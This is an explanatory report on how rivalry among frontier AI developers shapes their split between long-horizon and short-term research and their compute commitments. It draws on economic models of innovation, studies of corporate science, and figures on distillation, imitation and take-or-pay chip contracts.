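# How competition among frontier AI developers shapes spending on long-horizon and short-term research

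## The companies, their research and the meaning of a long horizon

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the public uses them through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each developer must divide limited money, staff and computing power (compute) between two kinds of research. Short-term research aims to improve a current product or the next model release. Long-horizon research has a payoff that is years away or highly uncertain, or is not intended for any planned product.

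Observers disagree about how competition among the developers affects the division of spending between long-horizon and short-term research. Some think it reduces long-horizon research, because a company that may lose its customers this year cannot easily wait five years for a result. Others think it supports such research, because it brings in money and chips that the researchers would not otherwise have had.

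### The frontier developers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five leading developers use. It counts chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. This report also covers a sixth company, Microsoft AI, which Epoch AI left out.

| Developer | Who pays | Compute in use, December 2025, in H100-equivalents (90% range) |
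|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Investors and customers | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | No estimate |

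Google, Meta and Microsoft fund their AI laboratories from large businesses that were profitable before the current race began. The laboratories do not get all of their parent companies' resources, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with systems such as content recommendation. Meta's laboratory also competes for chips with the software that ranks posts and advertisements.

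OpenAI and Anthropic are specialised companies with no older business to support them. They rent most of their chips from cloud providers and pay with investors' money and the revenue from their models. That revenue is large but doesn't cover their costs. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI remained far from profitable. These companies don't have to share chips with an advertising system, but they also have no parent company to cover losses in a bad year. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) listed compute, data and tolerance for prolonged losses among the conditions that favour Google, Microsoft and Meta.

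Microsoft competes with OpenAI but also owns a stake in it, possibly worth over 100 billion dollars. For years it relied on OpenAI's models for products such as its Copilot assistant, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, and the two companies loosened their partnership in April 2026. In October 2026, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff that a new Microsoft base model had beaten the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). By November, OpenAI had newer models and Microsoft was selling its own mainly on price. In *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI put one of its coding models at 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, which places Microsoft just behind the frontier.

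A portfolio manager told Axios that neither Meta nor SpaceXAI had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic by August 2026, and a Meta employee agreed about Meta (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). Chinese developers compete too, but the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### From idea to release

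A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. A company tunes them by having the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, gives an unusually full account of how an idea for improving such a network ends up in a product.

The idea might be a new arrangement of the network or a new source of data. The team first tries it on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, from 365 million active parameters upwards, and compares the results with the same ladder built the old way. To make the comparison exact, the team fits a curve to the old ladder:

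*L* = *A* · *C*⁻ᵅ + *E*

Here *L* is the loss, the model's error in predicting text it has not seen, and *C* is the compute used in training. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, while *A* and α set the height of the curve and how fast it falls. When the new design reaches a certain loss, the team uses the curve to find how much compute the old design would have needed to reach the same loss, then divides that by the compute the new design used. A result of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30% more compute.

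A good result on a small model is weak evidence that an idea will help a large one, because the benefits of new ideas often shrink as compute grows. An idea that seems efficient by a count of arithmetic operations can also prove inefficient on real hardware. Microsoft's team tested a variant of its network that scored 1.03, a gain of 3%, when the team counted arithmetic operations. When the team counted hours on its actual hardware, the variant scored 0.82, and the team kept the old layout.

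Microsoft's team also builds priorities into its combined test score, in which coding counts for half and general knowledge for a tenth. A change that improves coding therefore looks better than one that improves any other ability equally. There is also no obvious stage at which to start testing research whose effects don't show up in prediction error at all.

Changes that survive go into the main training run. Microsoft trained the base model on 30 trillion text fragments with about 8,000 chips. Lockwood inferred from the report's figures that this took about 510 hours, or three weeks, including time lost to failures and restarts. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Microsoft trained three specialist models this way, one for scientific reasoning, one for coding,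 and one for helpfulness and safety, then merged them into one. After safety tests, a company releases the model and begins inference, which means running the finished model, mostly for customers.

All of these stages use the same kinds of chips, so researchers compete for compute with colleagues preparing the next release and with paying customers. Without enough chips to test it at increasing scales, an idea remains a conjecture, whoever had it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development, and that in 2024 experiments used more of the research and development compute than final training runs did. Spare capacity is also hard to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for model output was growing much faster than supply.

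### Three properties of a long horizon

People use "long-term research" for three different things, which the organisation theorist James March separated in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He wrote that the search for new possibilities brings returns that are less certain, more remote in time and further from the part of the organisation that acts. In an AI company, these become the uncertainty of success, the time to payoff and the distance from any product. They often go together, but not always, as four projects show. The ratings below are rough judgements.

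| Project | Time to payoff | Uncertainty of success | Distance from a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new chatbot feature | Weeks or months | Low | None |
| The next large training run | Months | Low to moderate | Small |
| Continual learning | Unknown | High | Small, if it works |
| AlphaFold | Years | High at the start | Large |

The chatbot feature needs little comment. Users may ignore it, but the company finds out within weeks and has lost little.

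The training run is where people go wrong most often, because it looks like the grandest research a company does. It is certainly expensive, and it is general, since one model serves every product. But it is not speculative in the way that a search for a new kind of learning is. The fitted curve gives the team a forecast of the loss before it commits the chips. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* described scaling experiments in the same spirit, as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company spends the compute. The result also arrives soon. From Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in early March 2026, nine models in turn set the record on a capability index that Epoch AI maintains, never much more than two months apart. (Some, such as o3-pro, came from giving an existing model more time to think and not from a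 fresh run.)

A forecast of a model's prediction error leaves its capabilities uncertain, and its revenue even more so. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described a market in which the lead changes every few months. Anthropic reached its revenue target for the end of 2026 eight months early, while OpenAI missed targets of its own. A training run can therefore go exactly as planned and still disappoint commercially because a rival released something better three weeks earlier. Competition poses the same risk to the chatbot feature, so this risk does not make the run long-horizon research.

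Continual learning is close to the reverse case. Today's models stop changing when their training ends, and what a user explains in conversation does not enter their parameters. Researchers want models that keep learning after release without losing what they already know. Jerry Tworek, a former research leader at OpenAI, was among those who wanted to work on this. Nobody knows when a method will succeed, or whether the first promising one will keep working as it moves up the ladder. Yet a working method would quickly lead to a product, because a model that learned on the job would be worth more to almost every customer.

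AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, was long-horizon on all three counts when the work began. Biologists had struggled with the problem for decades, and no Google product depended on solving it. DeepMind first entered the field's public prediction contest in 2018 and came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement in 2020. The contest gave the team an agreed score, which continual learning lacks, so managers could see progress long before any payoff.

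Distinguishing between these properties matters when a company announces more research spending or cuts projects. If the extra compute goes to larger training runs, the research budget can multiply while long-horizon work stays flat or shrinks. A company under pressure to make cuts might keep a project that is unlikely to succeed but could transform its chatbot, and close a much safer project in biology. Calling both "long-term research" would hide that choice.

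### Exploration and exploitation

March called the two sides of the underlying choice exploration and exploitation, terms still used in the study of organisations. Exploration covers search, experiment, risk taking and discovery. Exploitation, a neutral term here, covers refinement, efficiency, selection and execution. A firm needs both, and they compete for the same resources. The next training run is mostly exploitation, despite its cost, because it refines methods that the company already trusts.

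March worried that firms which learn from experience drift towards exploitation without anyone deciding to. Refinement brings quick, clear results. As the firm gets better at what it already does, doing more of it becomes more rewarding, and an untried alternative looks worse by comparison even if it would eventually be better. *The myopia of learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) calls this the success trap. One of its examples is Ford, which became so good at making the Model T cheaply that changing to the Model A forced it to shut the factory for a long time. An AI developer in the same trap would be excellent at building one kind of model but have nobody left who knew how to build another.

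A firm can also fail by exploring too much. Most new ideas are bad, and even the good ones perform poorly until people have practice with them. A firm that drops each disappointing idea for the next never stays with one long enough to benefit from it, which Levinthal and March called the failure trap. The danger is immediate for OpenAI or Anthropic, because a company without a competitive product loses the customers and investors who pay for its chips. Its exploratory research would then end along with the rest of its work.

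March also built a small simulation to show why an organisation needs some people who do not fit. Fifty members and a shared organisational "code" each hold beliefs about thirty facts. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code is updated to reflect the beliefs of members who know more than it contains. When members adopted the code slowly, the organisation ended up knowing more, because people who kept their odd beliefs gave it something to learn from. March then let the facts change. With a fixed membership, knowledge rose for a while and then decayed to the level of chance. Replacing a tenth of the members each period prevented the decay, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. The model is far too simple to determine how many people a laboratory should hire, but it suggests that having a research staff who all believe in one recipe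 is a risk when that recipe may stop working.

A later paper, *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation* (Fang and Levinthal, 2009), found that exploitation can do worse than exploration even in the short run when a problem has several stages. A firm understands such a problem only partly, so the option that looks best to it can be a poor choice. Developing an AI model takes many stages, so the finding may well apply, though it comes from a general model and not from AI companies.

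March models competition by treating each firm's performance as a random draw, with only the best performer winning. Against a single rival whose performance is normally distributed, a firm can improve its chances only by raising its average. Against several, a wider spread of outcomes also helps. Its importance grows with the number of rivals, and with an unlimited number the average no longer matters. Five or six frontier developers are enough for a wider spread to help, so a company that wants to be first has a reason to back long shots. By the same reasoning, a company that mainly wants to avoid coming last has a reason to cut them first.

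## How rivalry changes the value of research that pays off late

A company has two reasons to value a distant payoff less than a near one. It has to wait for the money, and a rival may overtake it before the money arrives. One formula covers both:

value today = *V* · e^(−(*r* + *h*)*T*)

*V* is what the project will pay, and *T* is the number of years until it pays. The discount rate *r* is the yearly return the company could earn elsewhere, and *h* is the yearly risk that a rival overtakes the project, after which the project pays nothing.

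Suppose the discount rate is 10% and the company can afford only one of two projects. An improvement to its chatbot will pay 100 in one year. A new way for models to learn will pay 300 in five years.

| Yearly risk that a rival overtakes the project | Value today of 100 in one year | Value today of 300 in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 182 |
| 10% | 82 | 110 |
| 17.5% | 76 | 76 |
| 30% | 67 | 41 |

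Without rivals, the long project is worth twice as much as the short one. At a risk of 30% a year, the short project is worth more, because it has a 74% chance of surviving its single year, while the long project has only a 22% chance of surviving all five. The two are worth the same when e^(4(*r* + *h*)) equals 3, or when *h* is about 17.5%. The managers are equally patient in every row, since *r* is always 10%.

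Rivals may threaten the chatbot more than the long project, though. Every competitor is improving its chatbot, while perhaps only one or two are looking for the same new learning method. If the risk is 30% for the chatbot and 10% for the long project, the long project is again worth more, at 110 compared with 67. A company can therefore have a sound commercial reason to work on what its rivals neglect.

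The formula makes the risk look more knowable than it is. Richard Nelson, an economist who had studied research spending since the 1950s, later criticised his own early work for the same reason. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that people often did not imagine the path a technology ended up taking, let alone give it a probability. A research director cannot look up *h* and has to guess what rivals are doing, often from rumours. The example shows the direction of competitive pressure, but it isn't enough to settle a real decision.

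### How much of a discovery its owner can keep

So far *V* has meant what the company itself earns. A discovery is usually worth more than that in total, because other people benefit without paying. Economists use "appropriability" for the share of the total that the company can keep, and "spillover" for the benefit to competitors.

Nelson (1959) and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, give the classic explanations of why companies do too little basic research. Knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. It is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge an idea until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Arrow added that using an idea in a product tends to reveal it, and that employees take what they know with them when they change jobs. Patents only partly prevent copying, because nobody can say exactly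 where one idea ends and a similar one begins.

Companies have the least incentive to fund basic research, because its output is mainly useful for doing more research. A company can hardly charge every later inventor who builds on its idea, as it would charge customers for a product. Arrow concluded that governments or other nonprofit bodies would have to pay for much of this work.

In the example, even a company with no risk of being overtaken must keep about half of the 300 for the long project to be worth as much as the short one. If both projects face a 10% risk each year, it must keep about three quarters. Both figures assume that it keeps everything the chatbot improvement earns. Low appropriability and the risk of being overtaken therefore compound each other.

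Large, diversified firms have advantages in funding research that pays off late. Nelson argued in 1959 that a firm with a broad technological base is more likely to have a use for whatever its researchers find. Google, with its search engine, cloud business and phones, fits that description better than Anthropic does. But this difference matters less in AI than it did in chemicals or electronics, because one general-purpose model has thousands of uses. A specialised developer can profit from almost any discovery that improves its model, though less easily from a discovery about proteins. Arrow argued that large corporations can also insure themselves against failure by running many projects, each small compared with their net revenue. That is easier for Google or Microsoft than for a company that still makes losses.

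After studying the transistor, Nelson also came to think that he had drawn too sharp a line between basic research and practical work. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Working out how it operated led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Much research that aims at deep understanding begins with a practical puzzle like this one, and Nelson counted computer science among the fields where this happens. A company that studies why its models behave as they do may get something useful early, even if the main payoff is years away.

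### Why a rival can make research worth more

Arrow's paper also contains the best-known argument on the other side. If an invention lowers production costs and would earn whoever controls it a monopoly profit of *P′*, an outsider who earns nothing now would gain all of *P′*, but a monopolist who already earns *P* would gain only *P′* − *P*, because the new profit replaces the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it gives a secure monopolist less reason to innovate than a newcomer.

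Replacing its own profits can greatly reduce what a monopolist gains from a long project. Suppose the project would pay 300 in five years, but 150 of that would only replace profits from the monopolist's existing product. The gain is then 150, worth 91 today, which is barely more than the short project's 90 even without a rival. By this reasoning, Google had something to lose from chatbots because they might draw people away from its search engine, while OpenAI had no search engine to protect.

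Arrow used "monopoly" to mean a firm that others cannot challenge. He treated a temporary lead that any newcomer with a better invention could take as closer to competition. An AI developer that expects to lose its lead within months has few profits from existing products to protect, so the replacement effect gives it little reason to hold back on research.

Incumbents can also have a reason to innovate first. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, a survey of the field, explain an argument by the economists Gilbert and Newbery. A monopolist that makes the next invention stays a monopolist. If a newcomer makes it, the two share the market and, unless they collude, earn less between them than the monopolist earned alone. The monopolist therefore has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain, and will pay more to invent first.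 The argument applies to improvements that leave the old product saleable. If the invention would wipe out the old product, the replacement effect matters more.

Rivalry can also be a reason to choose the long project if the race has a single large prize. At a risk of 30% a year, the long project beats the short one only if it pays more than about 495. Suppose an ordinary success would earn 300, but the first company to build a model that learns on the job would take most of the market and earn 600. The long project is then worth 81 today, against 67 for the chatbot.

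The fear of falling behind can have the same result. Suppose the company will lose business worth 250 in year five unless it has the new method by then. In that case, finishing the long project brings 550 in all, which is worth 74 today and again beats the short project's 67. But if the company would instead lose those customers next year without the chatbot improvement, the 250 counts toward the short project, which is then worth 235, while the long one is still worth 41.

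Much of the disagreement about how competition affects long-horizon research comes from people having different losses in mind. Those who think competition increases spending on it tend to be thinking of a discovery that decides which companies survive, while those who think competition reduces spending tend to be thinking of customers who will leave this quarter. AI companies face both risks, but the loss of customers is much easier to measure.

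Adding rivals to a race does not always increase research. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a 1976 model by Kamien and Schwartz in which firms compete for a patent and each can pay to go faster. More competition raises the chance that another firm will get the patent. Firms at first respond by speeding up, but beyond some point their chance of winning looks too small to justify the expense.

### The inverted U

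*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses one model to explain how competition can both encourage and discourage research. In the model, an industry has two firms, and either their technology is equally good or one firm is one step ahead. The firm that is behind can catch up through its own research, and it also copies the leader at a rate *k* without spending anything.

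When the firms are level, competition squeezes the profits of both, and a firm that moves ahead escapes the squeeze. Each level firm puts this much effort into research:

*n*₀ = √(*k*² + 2Δ*π*) − *k*

Here *π* is the profit of a firm that is ahead. Δ measures competition and runs from ½, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they compete away all their profits. Level firms do more research as competition increases, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect.

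A firm that is behind earns nothing to begin with, so competition cannot make its present position worse. What competition does is lower the profit that it would earn by drawing level. Its research effort is:

*n*₋₁ = √(*k*² + *n*₀² + 2*π*) − *k* − *n*₀

The value of research that pays off late falls as competition rises. Economists call this the Schumpeterian effect, after Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that firms need the prospect of high profits to innovate.

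Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. Let *π* be 0.5 and *k* be 0.3.

| Competition (Δ) | Effort of each level firm | Effort of a firm that is behind | Innovation rate of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.785 |
| 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.804 |
| 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.790 |

As competition increases, the industry's innovation rate rises and then falls, in an inverted U. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so the industry stays level most of the time, and in that state more competition raises innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead and the other has little reason to chase it, so the industry spends more of its time in the state where more competition lowers innovation. With these numbers, the hump is only about 2% high, and competition changes who does the research far more than it changes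 the total.

Aghion and colleagues studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin, so an industry with a 5% margin scored 0.95. Across 354 combinations of industry and year, innovation rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, close to the median, and then fell.

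Innovation can change how competitive an industry is, so the team also looked at changes in competition that came from outside the industry, including the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and interventions by the British monopolies commission. The curve kept its shape. It also appeared when the team used research spending instead of patents, but far fewer firms had reported their spending, and the result was not statistically significant. The lack of significance matters here because companies decide their research spending more directly than their number of patents.

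Later studies have had mixed results. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Hashmi found that innovation fell with competition in American data, and a Spanish study found that it rose. Correa found that competition and innovation rose together until 1982, when the United States set up a specialised court for patent appeals, and found no relationship after that. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that the relationship is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so this verdict is not neutral, but the survey reports the contrary findings openly.

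The curve doesn't show where AI companies sit on it. A company with an operating loss would score above 1 on this measure, beyond the point that is supposed to represent perfect competition. OpenAI's losses reflect heavy spending on research and chips as well as pressure on prices, so its score would be a poor measure of the competition it faces.

The difference between level firms and followers is more useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close together in 2025 and 2026, so the model suggests rivalry would push them towards more research. Meta and SpaceXAI were behind, so rivalry would make catching up less rewarding for them. Their enormous spending is a reason to doubt the model, or to think they expected the eventual reward to be far larger than current profits. Real AI leaders also plainly do research, whereas leaders in the model never do, because any follower would immediately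 copy their previous technology.

The model also doesn't distinguish long-horizon from short-term research, because every step in it is the same size and brings its profit as soon as it succeeds. A company could escape competition with a better coding model within months or with a new theory of learning in five years, and both would fit the inverted U equally well. The extra research done under competition may therefore be short-term.

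### What happened in the older corporate laboratories

Studies of corporate science are more relevant to the question, because scientific papers are a rough measure of research that is some distance from a product. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) followed more than 4,000 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006 and matched them to about 450,000 scientific articles written or co-written by company employees.

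Among companies that published at all, the average number of papers fell by about 20% per decade. Among those already publishing in the early 1980s, it fell by about 25% per decade, from 19 papers a year to about 14. The number of papers fell most in the most influential journals and hardly changed in the least influential. Patents increased. At IBM, for example, papers fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while yearly patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

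Science most likely remained useful but brought less profit to the companies that paid for it. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi used stock market values to test two other explanations, that these companies were doing as much science as before but publishing less of it, or that science had become more expensive. If new science had become more expensive to produce, or publishing had become riskier, investors should have valued a company's existing body of science more highly. They valued it less, while the value they put on patents held steady. The patents also relied on science at least as much as before.

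Competition may be one cause, but the study did not test it against the other possible causes. Companies had also narrowed their range of products, found it easier to buy inventions from universities and start-ups, and perhaps come under more pressure from shareholders. The evidence from Chinese imports on how competition affects research is mixed. One study that Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi cite found that European firms facing more Chinese competition raised their research spending and patented more, while another found that exposed American firms patented less.

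A follow-up study, *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021), looked directly at rivals. It covered 3,807 American manufacturing companies and 800,000 papers from 1980 to 2015. An inventor whose patent cites a scientific paper has probably used the science, so the team counted how often each company's papers were cited in its own patents and in its rivals' patents. They gave more weight to citations from close competitors than to those from companies in different markets.

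Companies published more when they used their own science and less when rivals used it. One more citation from a rival was associated with 0.21 fewer papers a year, and one more from the company's own patents with 0.33 more. Both figures are for a company with the average output of about 19 papers a year, so the changes are modest. A few prolific companies pulled that average up, and the median company published only one paper a year.

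A promising field can attract a company and its rivals at the same time, which would make such a comparison harder to interpret. To address this, the team used differences in state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some rivals than for others. They still did not claim that their estimates showed cause and effect.

Papers that a company used itself were also far more likely to attract citations from outside, so a company that wants to protect its most useful science is trying to protect the science that others want. But when the team weighted outside use by closeness to the company's own market, the count fell by about two thirds. Most of the companies that used the science were not taking its customers. Frontier AI developers sell very similar products to the same customers, so a larger share of their spillovers probably goes to firms that can hurt them.

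Both Xerox and other companies benefited from research at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. PARC's work on the graphical user interface made money for Apple and Microsoft. Its laser printer was close to Xerox's main business, and Arora, Belenzon and Sheer note that such inventions recouped the investment in PARC, at least for a time.

### Why the Bell Labs monopoly matters

For most of Bell Labs' history, AT&T paid for the laboratory while running nearly all of the American telephone system, with no rival that could take its customers. People who want AI companies to do more long-horizon research often cite Bell Labs as the example, but the comparison leaves out this source of funding. *Killing the Golden Goose*, a blog post about corporate research, links the large laboratories of both AT&T and IBM to their monopolies.

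AT&T's *h* was close to zero, so waiting five or ten years cost it little more than interest. It also kept an unusually large share of the value, because almost any improvement to telephones improved its own network. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier period. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, they report that American companies of the 1920s and 1930s were more likely to invest in science if they were large and operated in concentrated industries. These companies also had to make up for weak university research in the fields they depended on.

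Bell Labs shows that a secure company can support long-horizon research for decades, but not that a company like OpenAI could do so while a rival threatens its revenue. The nearest modern equivalent is Google before 2022, when its search advertising faced little competition and DeepMind could spend years on protein structures. Google still has that income, but its rivals now sell products that answer many of the same questions as its search engine.

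It does not follow that monopoly is better for innovation. The replacement effect applied fully to AT&T. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a study by Watzinger and colleagues that found substantial increases in innovation after the American government broke up the company. A famous laboratory can shrink while the industry around it becomes more inventive, although the new inventions may be ones that pay off sooner.

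### How long an AI lead lasts

No model held the capability record for much longer than two months in the year to March 2026, as the previous section described. The commercial lead changed more slowly. According to Axios, OpenAI looked unbeatable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's Gemini models moved ahead and took some of OpenAI's consumer business. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from companies. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and was again among the leaders on important tests.

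Losing the record does not destroy a company's work, so these figures should not go straight into the formula. Much of what OpenAI had learned by the autumn of 2025, for example, was still useful in GPT-5.5. If a company that lost the record every two months counted as overtaken each time, *h* would be about six a year. A project that paid 100 in one year would then be worth about 0.2 today, and no company would start one.

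A low score on a ranking can still cost a developer revenue. Managers at several large companies told Axios that their technical teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. The loss may therefore come within months. The next release might protect that revenue, but a project that would restore the developer's position in five years would not.

Yet the lead passed among the same three companies. Each lost it, or came close to losing it, without dropping out, and had enough money and chips to come back. For long-horizon research at such a company, the risk that matters is losing the means to continue, which was much less likely than having the second-best model in any given month. No one knows whether the risk of losing the means to continue was above or below 17.5% a year.

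### What rivals can copy

When a company makes a breakthrough, others follow quickly. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. It estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is largely guesswork. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version of DeepMind's protein system, within seven months of its release.

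Suppose a discovery would earn 100 a year for three years if nobody copied it, but rivals match it after seven months and compete the profit away. It then earns 58 instead of 300. If the discovery took five years to make, its discounted value when the research began was 35, even with no risk that a rival would make it first. On these assumptions, quick imitation reduces the value of long-horizon research as much as the risk of losing the race does.

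A follower saves money because it can skip the leader's failed experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, say it can learn what works by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how the leader's model behaves or training on that model's outputs. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. If followers do skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute, but Denain and Wu could not tell whether this happens from the figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

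Training on a rival's outputs, usually called distillation, is the most direct of these methods. The follower sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower doesn't need access to the strong model's parameters or the research behind it. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way.

DeepSeek's own experiments give an idea of how much this transfers. The company used R1's outputs to train smaller Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores below, from Epoch AI, are percentages on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and a set of hard science questions (GPQA).

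| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student model kept most of its teacher's ability, at least on these tests. The smallest did well on ordinary mathematics but scored less than half as high as its teacher on the other two tests. How much a rival gains therefore depends on the size of its own model and the skill it wants.

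Epoch AI cautiously estimates that distillation lets a follower reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distilled models may do worse on tasks outside the usual tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. A new training run might take three months, while the leader keeps advancing.

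Distillation copies abilities that a model already shows in its answers, but imitators don't learn from it how the developer produced them or what to try next. A company with a new training method can keep using it to build better models, while an imitator has to wait for each one to appear. The gains from a discovery are therefore harder to copy if it leads to a series of improvements than if it leads to a single product.

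Ideas also flow towards the leaders. Epoch AI points out that companies with a lot of compute read the papers of those with little, and hire their researchers. In the older industries too, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found that companies had higher stock market values when their rivals had published more science. Learning from others takes people who understand the work, so a company that closes its exploratory groups may no longer be able to judge which outside ideas are worth testing. This is a reason to keep some long-horizon research even when much of its output leaks to rivals.

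### Publishing less

A company that worries about imitation can keep its results secret. Press reports in 2025 described new limits on what researchers at Google DeepMind could publish. Secrecy protects a company's lead on a method, but it can't stop rivals from learning from the finished model. It therefore protects ideas best before they reach a product, and long-horizon research is at that stage for most of its duration.

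Meta has wavered over whether to release its models' parameters for anyone to download. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 arguing that open models were the way forward. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta's next model was reportedly going to be closed, with open versions promised for later. Competition has also pushed companies toward open models. The Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek succeeded with an open one.

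Secrecy has drawbacks for the company itself. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi list what firms gain by letting scientists publish: closer ties with outside researchers, a reputation with investors and customers, and a benefit that staff value. Publishing matters especially to a researcher whose project may take five years, because papers are the main evidence of progress before anything ships. If the company forbids publication and then cancels the project, the researcher has little to show for the time.

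Secrecy can make long-horizon research less productive for the field while making it more profitable for the company that pays for it. Arrow thought that the early stages of research called for many different approaches, and that each decision about what to try next should draw on everything learned so far. When companies hide their results, several of them may spend years on the same dead end.

Secrecy also removes the measure that the studies of corporate science relied on, the number of published papers. If an AI company publishes fewer papers, it may have cut exploratory work, or it may consider the work too valuable to share.

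## How rivalry drives spending on chips and data centres

Spending on chips is harder to hide than a discovery, because much of it appears in the public accounts of AI developers or their suppliers. Those accounts show developers promising to pay for compute years before they know whether they will need it.

### From a rival's model to a revenue target

A round of spending often starts when customers want more than a company can supply. Demand for coding assistants grew rapidly in early 2026, and Anthropic's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion by April, as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic did not have enough chips to meet this demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and that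 when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. A rival's stronger model can also lead to more spending, because the company that falls behind needs compute to train a competing model.

The company then has to forecast how much capacity it will need. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had to arrange capacity years before knowing how much revenue it would bring, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

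Next the developer reserves the capacity. Anthropic's agreement with Google runs until July 2033 and its agreement with Amazon until April 2036. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. The industry calls such terms "take-or-pay".

Developers then have to aim for enough revenue to cover their fixed payments. In early November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that $69.8 billion of its commitments would fall due in the twelve months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Its revenue from July to September was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing at that level, it would fall slightly short of the year's commitments and leave nothing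 for salaries.

Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments. Most can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. To reach its target, Anthropic has to keep releasing models that customers prefer, which takes more compute. Each success also gives its rivals a reason to raise their own forecasts.

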